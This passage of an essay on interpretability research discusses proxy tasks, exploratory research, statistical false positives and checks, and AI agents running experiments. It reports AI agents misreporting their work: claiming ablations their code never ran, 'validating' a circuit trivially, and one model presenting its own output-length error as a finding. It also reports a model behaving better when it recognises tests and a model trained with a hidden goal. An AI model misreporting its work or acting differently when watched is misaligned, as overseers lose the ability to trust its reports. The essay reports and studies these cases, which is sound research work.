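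In one project that the team supervised, for example, researchers compared a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, with the base model it was made from. The two models' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those that begin with "Wait" and go back over earlier steps. Once such a sentence had begun, the base model could continue it fairly well. The researchers guessed that the extra training had mainly taught the reasoning model when to go back. To check this, they let the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to go back. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

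The DeepMind team's leading example of a proxy task is less clear-cut. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misbehaviour had fallen to 0%, because the model was much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The DeepMind team presents this as progress on a proxy task, but Lindsey says the project began when somebody wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Aiming for a higher rate would have biased the measurement the researchers needed.

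Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a finding at the end but not very helpful before that. In another project he supervised, researchers spent a month or two on the question "What is the Assistant?" before they found a direction that seemed to represent the model's character as an assistant. A two-week limit with one extension might have stopped them. The DeepMind team thinks Lindsey's group can explore more freely because it has excellent judgement and early access to new models, where there is more to discover. That is plausible, and it implies that the right time limit depends on how much others have already explored the model.

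*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares practical interpretability to the work of Venetian glassmakers, who made spectacles around 1600. Galileo used Venetian glass to improve the newly invented spyglass from threefold to twentyfold magnification, and the Venetian Senate doubled his salary because the instrument could reveal distant ships. Then he pointed it at the sky, with no practical reason to do so, and saw the moons of Jupiter. David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab at Northeastern University, wants researchers to ask what thinking is, even if the answer has no obvious use.

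A reader named Davi objected that the story made Galileo's curiosity look idle, when Galileo had long worked on the great scientific questions of his day and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and edited the post to explain Galileo's interest in Copernicus's theory that the Earth orbits the Sun. The corrected story is a better guide to exploration because Galileo had a question, even though he had no practical task. He had also tried his telescope on ships, and anyone could confirm what he saw once the ships came closer. But we can't tell from one famous success how often such curiosity leads to a discovery, since few people remember the explorers who found nothing.

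The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries and that some researchers should pursue it. Team members disagree about how much priority this research deserves. They recommend more practical work because they believe most interpretability researchers already prefer to follow their curiosity.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, takes a third position in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He thinks open-ended exploration is unusually good at producing breakthroughs but agrees that a field needs feedback. He proposes that this feedback come from testing how well researchers understand a model, without requiring a practical use. For example, they could write an explanation of when a feature is active, replace the real activations with those the explanation predicts, and check whether the model still performs as well. Such a test might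 well have caught the problem with the tanh penalty, because a feature that nobody can interpret is hard to explain accurately. But every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers have to use weaker tests for now.

In 2026, a critic of the DeepMind team's approach argued that proxy tasks displace research aimed at understanding models. Studying a model's internals takes extra effort, but on a proxy task it is compared with methods that treat the model as a black box. A project may explain something new about a model and still score lower than a simpler method. If scores decide which projects continue, the critic expects researchers to stop studying internals, even if nobody intended that.

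The team had partly answered this objection in advance, because a proxy task can itself test understanding. In one such task, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others tried to discover it without being told. When a project aims to explain something, the team mainly asks for a correct prediction that is not obvious. In the project on reasoning models, the team did not think it very important to compare the researchers' method of finding differences between the models with other methods. The objection therefore has more force against projects that aim to produce a better method, where the team does insist on comparisons with simpler ones. Even there, the objection is a prediction about which projects researchers will abandon, and neither side has counted them.

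## How to test what exploration turned up

Exploring a model usually produces a list of promising patterns, some of which will be false. A false pattern may come from chance, the choice of data or the method, and a test that catches false patterns from one source can miss those from the others.

### How many false findings to expect

In this invented example, a researcher is looking for features that represent a hidden harmful purpose in a prompt. They have a sparse autoencoder with 10,000 features and a set of prompts that colleagues have labelled "hidden purpose" or "ordinary". Unknown to the researcher, none of the features is related to the label.

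The researcher holds out half of the prompts and explores the rest. They keep each feature whose P value for the difference between the two kinds of prompt is below 0.001. One unrelated feature in 1,000 will pass by chance, so they should expect about 10 candidates. People tend to see meaningful patterns in random data, so the researcher can probably think of a convincing explanation for several of them.

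They then test the 10 candidates on the held-out prompts. At the usual threshold of 0.05, an average of 0.5 features will pass. If the features vary independently, there is a 39% chance that at least one does. Dividing 0.05 by the number of candidates, which statisticians call the Bonferroni correction, gives a threshold of 0.005. This lowers the average to 0.05 and the chance to about 5%. Without held-out data, the researcher would have to divide by all 10,000 features, and a real but modest effect would probably fail. The held-out prompts can be used only once, however, because a researcher who adjusts a failed candidate and tests it on them again is exploring those prompts too.

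Now suppose one feature tracks prompt length, and its strength is a tenth of the word count. People who hide a harmful purpose tend to add a cover story, so their prompts average 60 words, compared with 40 for ordinary prompts.

| Prompts compared | Average strength, hidden purpose | Average strength, ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration data | 6 | 4 |
| Held-out data | 6 | 4 |
| Held-out data, 50-word prompts only | 5 | 5 |

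This feature passes both tests because the held-out prompts differ in length just as the others do. More data would only make the researcher more confident in the mistake. The feature fails when the researcher compares prompts of equal length, but they will do that only if they have considered length as a possible explanation.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain where the signal predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance, like the 10 features above.

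*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" to mean any case in which a full analysis finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Researchers have found many by applying interpretability methods to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Saliency maps still looked plausible, probes detected properties of the input, and sparse autoencoders produced features that seemed meaningful. Using methods that intervene on a network, researchers have also found circuits in random networks and fitted explanations to such networks with causal abstraction, which matches the steps of a proposed algorithm to parts of a network and tests the match by swapping activations.

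An experiment in the paper illustrates how a probe can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. The researchers trained probes to distinguish positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, an older language model, and the probes beat guessing at every layer. They then did the same with 100 copies of BERT that had random weights, and could not statistically distinguish the trained model from the copies at any layer. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so a review that contains "dreadful" still produces different activations from one that contains "delightful", and a probe can learn the difference.

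The same comparison can also support a claim. When the researchers trained probes to identify parts of speech, BERT's middle layers did better than the random copies. In another experiment, they predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small model's activations on the place names. The model's initial encoding of the words accounted for about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end. The trained layers did better, and in the final layers the difference was far too large to be due to chance. So the trained layers seem to build a better representation of geography, but most of the probe's success comes from information already in the initial encoding.

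To calculate a P value for such a comparison, a researcher counts the random networks that score at least as well as the trained one:

P = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If three of 100 random networks match the trained one, P is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none of 20 match, P is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 networks can be enough to meet the usual threshold of 0.05.

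The paper's broader remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would specify the behaviour and inputs they want to explain, the kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure error. They would then report the remaining error and how much the answer varies with the data and the settings. If several explanations fit equally well, researchers would report all of them. The framework explicitly leaves out exploratory work, because the purpose of that work is to generate hypotheses. Researchers can therefore follow up a hunch without these steps, but they need to complete them before telling other people that the hunch is correct.

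Beating a random network is a minimal requirement, as the paper acknowledges. If a probe scores no better on the trained model than on a random network, its score is no evidence that training created the information, but the trained model may still use it.

### Why the problem keeps returning

Years earlier, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) had given a similar warning that interpretability relied too much on unverified intuition. It used saliency maps as one example. In 2018, other researchers had replaced networks' weights with random ones and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps. A simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network, often produced similar images. People find edges meaningful, so the maps looked right whether or not they reflected the network's reasoning.

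Their other example was the study of single units. Researchers had found a unit in a text model that tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and it attracted a lot of attention. When others removed it, the model could detect sentiment almost as well as before. Leavitt and Morcos had also trained image classifiers with a penalty on units that respond mainly to one class of image. The networks learned to work with few such units, and some performed better. The two therefore advised researchers to study properties spread across many units.

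Researchers have since followed much of this advice. They use sparse autoencoders to look for directions across many units, and they now routinely intervene on models. But both kinds of method have also produced false positives, so comparisons are still necessary even with better methods.

One explanation is that interpretability researchers learned their habits in machine learning. In most of that field, people can work fast with weak statistics and still make progress, because public benchmarks quickly expose bad ideas. But no benchmark measures whether someone has understood a network, so a wrong explanation can go undetected until somebody designs a test for it.

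Neuroscientists demonstrated the danger on the 6502, a computer chip that engineers understand completely. They applied standard neuroscience tools to it, including removing parts and looking for simple patterns in the activity of many parts at once. Removing certain transistors stopped one video game but not others, which might suggest that those transistors are specialised for that game. The analyses produced plausible explanations but did not reveal how the chip works.

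Interpretability researchers could build a similar test by training networks to contain a known algorithm and checking whether their methods find it. This is worth doing, but researchers can't be sure that a network trained in the normal way learned the algorithm they expected, and a network forced to learn it may not resemble an ordinary one. A method that passes the test deserves more trust, but its findings about other models still need checking.

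### Six checks, in order

Each of these checks catches a different error. The examples continue with the researcher who is looking for a hidden-purpose feature.

1. Write down the claim and its rivals. This catches claims that are too vague to be wrong. Leavitt and Morcos begin with the claim that selective units are "the foundation" of a network's function, which no result could refute. Their final version predicts that removing units that respond to curves will reduce accuracy on round objects, and that the loss will be larger for more selective units. It also states a rival, that removing a direction spread across many units will do more damage. For the hidden-purpose feature, the rivals include length, a telltale word and the topic of the prompt.

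2. Choose examples at random. This catches cherry-picking, including the accidental kind. The prompts that activate a feature most strongly may not be typical, so the researcher should also look at weak activations and at prompts where the feature is inactive. Artificial examples can mislead too. Leavitt and Morcos describe a unit that responds to images of random static. A program that constructs the ideal image for this unit may produce a plain grey square.

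3. Test the claim on held-out data. This catches patterns that arose by chance. The researcher should also match the prompts for each rival on the list, because held-out data alone would not expose the length feature.

4. Compare the result with an untrained network and a simple baseline. The untrained network catches patterns that come from the input or the method. The baseline catches explanations that are more elaborate than they need to be. If a word count predicts the label as well as the feature does, the prediction is no evidence that the feature represents anything more than length.

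5. Intervene on the model. This catches information that is present but that the model does not use. If the feature represents a hidden purpose, changing its strength should change how the model responds, and a change of the same size in a random direction should have less effect.

6. Report how many things were examined. This catches selective reporting. Ten candidates from 10,000 features are what chance would produce at a threshold of 0.001, while 10 from 50 would be remarkable. The count should include the layers, thresholds and sets of prompts that the researcher tried and abandoned.

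The fifth check needs particular care because networks often have backups. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network receives a 0 or a 1, two parts called A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Deleting A, by fixing it at 0, changes nothing because B still works, so a researcher might conclude that A is irrelevant. Another might delete B and conclude that A is the whole mechanism. But if they give the network a 0 and set either part to 1, the output becomes 1. This shows that both parts matter, which deleting only one of them does not. In a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish between the possible explanations.

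Most of the checks take little compute. Comparing the network with an untrained one need not involve any training. Shuffling the labels or randomising a single block of the network takes at most about one extra run of the model per comparison. Thinking of rival explanations is harder, and a sceptical colleague may be better at it than the person who found the pattern.

### Whether a striking pattern is enough

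Researchers disagree about how far to trust what exploration seems to show, and each side is right about a different kind of error. Leavitt and Morcos advise researchers to "question their 'wow'" and to be more sceptical of a picture the more intuitive it feels. Olah and Jermyn think a signal of structure can be convincing without a statistical test.

If a pattern is intricate enough, a researcher doesn't need to check whether it arose by chance. The points in Yanai and Lercher's data set form a gorilla, and nobody needs held-out data to know that this wasn't an accident. But the gorilla is evidence that somebody made up the data, not a discovery about exercise and body mass.

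The pattern in the weights between curve detectors passes more of the checks. An untrained network has random weights, so a researcher can know it would lack the pattern without running one. But a researcher can't learn from the pattern how much the network relies on those units to recognise a dog, or whether they also respond to something else. Answering the first question requires an intervention, and answering the second requires testing the units on a random sample of images.

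A striking pattern can show that something is there, but not what it is or what it does. When a comparison with an untrained network takes only a few minutes, it is worth running.

### When AI agents do the exploring

AI agents can now generate and test hypotheses about models far more cheaply than people can. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) says that by late 2025, general coding agents such as Claude Code would look for a circuit in a model when asked. Tan thinks the bottleneck has moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them. Some agents reported that they had removed parts of a network to test a claim, but their code contained no such experiment. Another "validated" part of a circuit only by checking that it appeared in a list.

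Agents have since become much better at choosing experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data. The participants designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each task. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

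The experts were still better at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, the number that sets a run's random choices. An agent that rarely does this would probably mistake some of the 10 chance features for discoveries.

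Jaffe and Sherburn also gave the models a score to aim for, which interpretability researchers usually lack. When they withheld it on four tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With so few tasks the drop could be chance, and the experts had worked with the score, but it is still a reason not to assume that agents will do as well on interpretability. More encouragingly, when the testers made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions in advance and listed the results that would make it abandon an experiment, which is close to the first of the six checks.

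An agent can also mistake its own error for a discovery. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' outputs that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and that in research tasks they struggled to pick out the key findings.

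It is less clear how good agents are at choosing what to investigate. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI proposals with the papers that researchers in the same areas later wrote. In that comparison, models were weakest at turning a research direction into a concrete approach. But the benchmark rewards agreement with what people did, so a good idea that nobody pursued would count against a model. Researchers also don't fully agree on which ideas are good. Anthropic used experienced researchers' preferences to label 92 comparisons between AI safety research proposals, and estimates that other researchers agree with those labels 77% of the time.

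Even an agent that makes no mistakes will produce more false findings if it explores more. Suppose 100 agents each search 10,000 unrelated features, as the researcher did in the first example. About 1,000 features in total will pass the first test, and 50 of those will pass the second at a threshold of 0.05, or five at 0.005. Each of those five could appear in a report that looks as careful as the researcher's to a reader who doesn't know about the other agents. However, operators can automatically log every analysis their agents run, including the ones that failed, while a human explorer rarely remembers them all.

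Tan's group is building another agent to review the exploring agent's work. It checks whether the code follows the plan, whether the results can be reproduced and whether the finding holds in new cases. Tan says nobody yet knows how to evaluate the reviewer. One partial test would be to give the exploring agent a network with random weights, without telling it that they are random, and see whether the reviewer accepts its reported findings.
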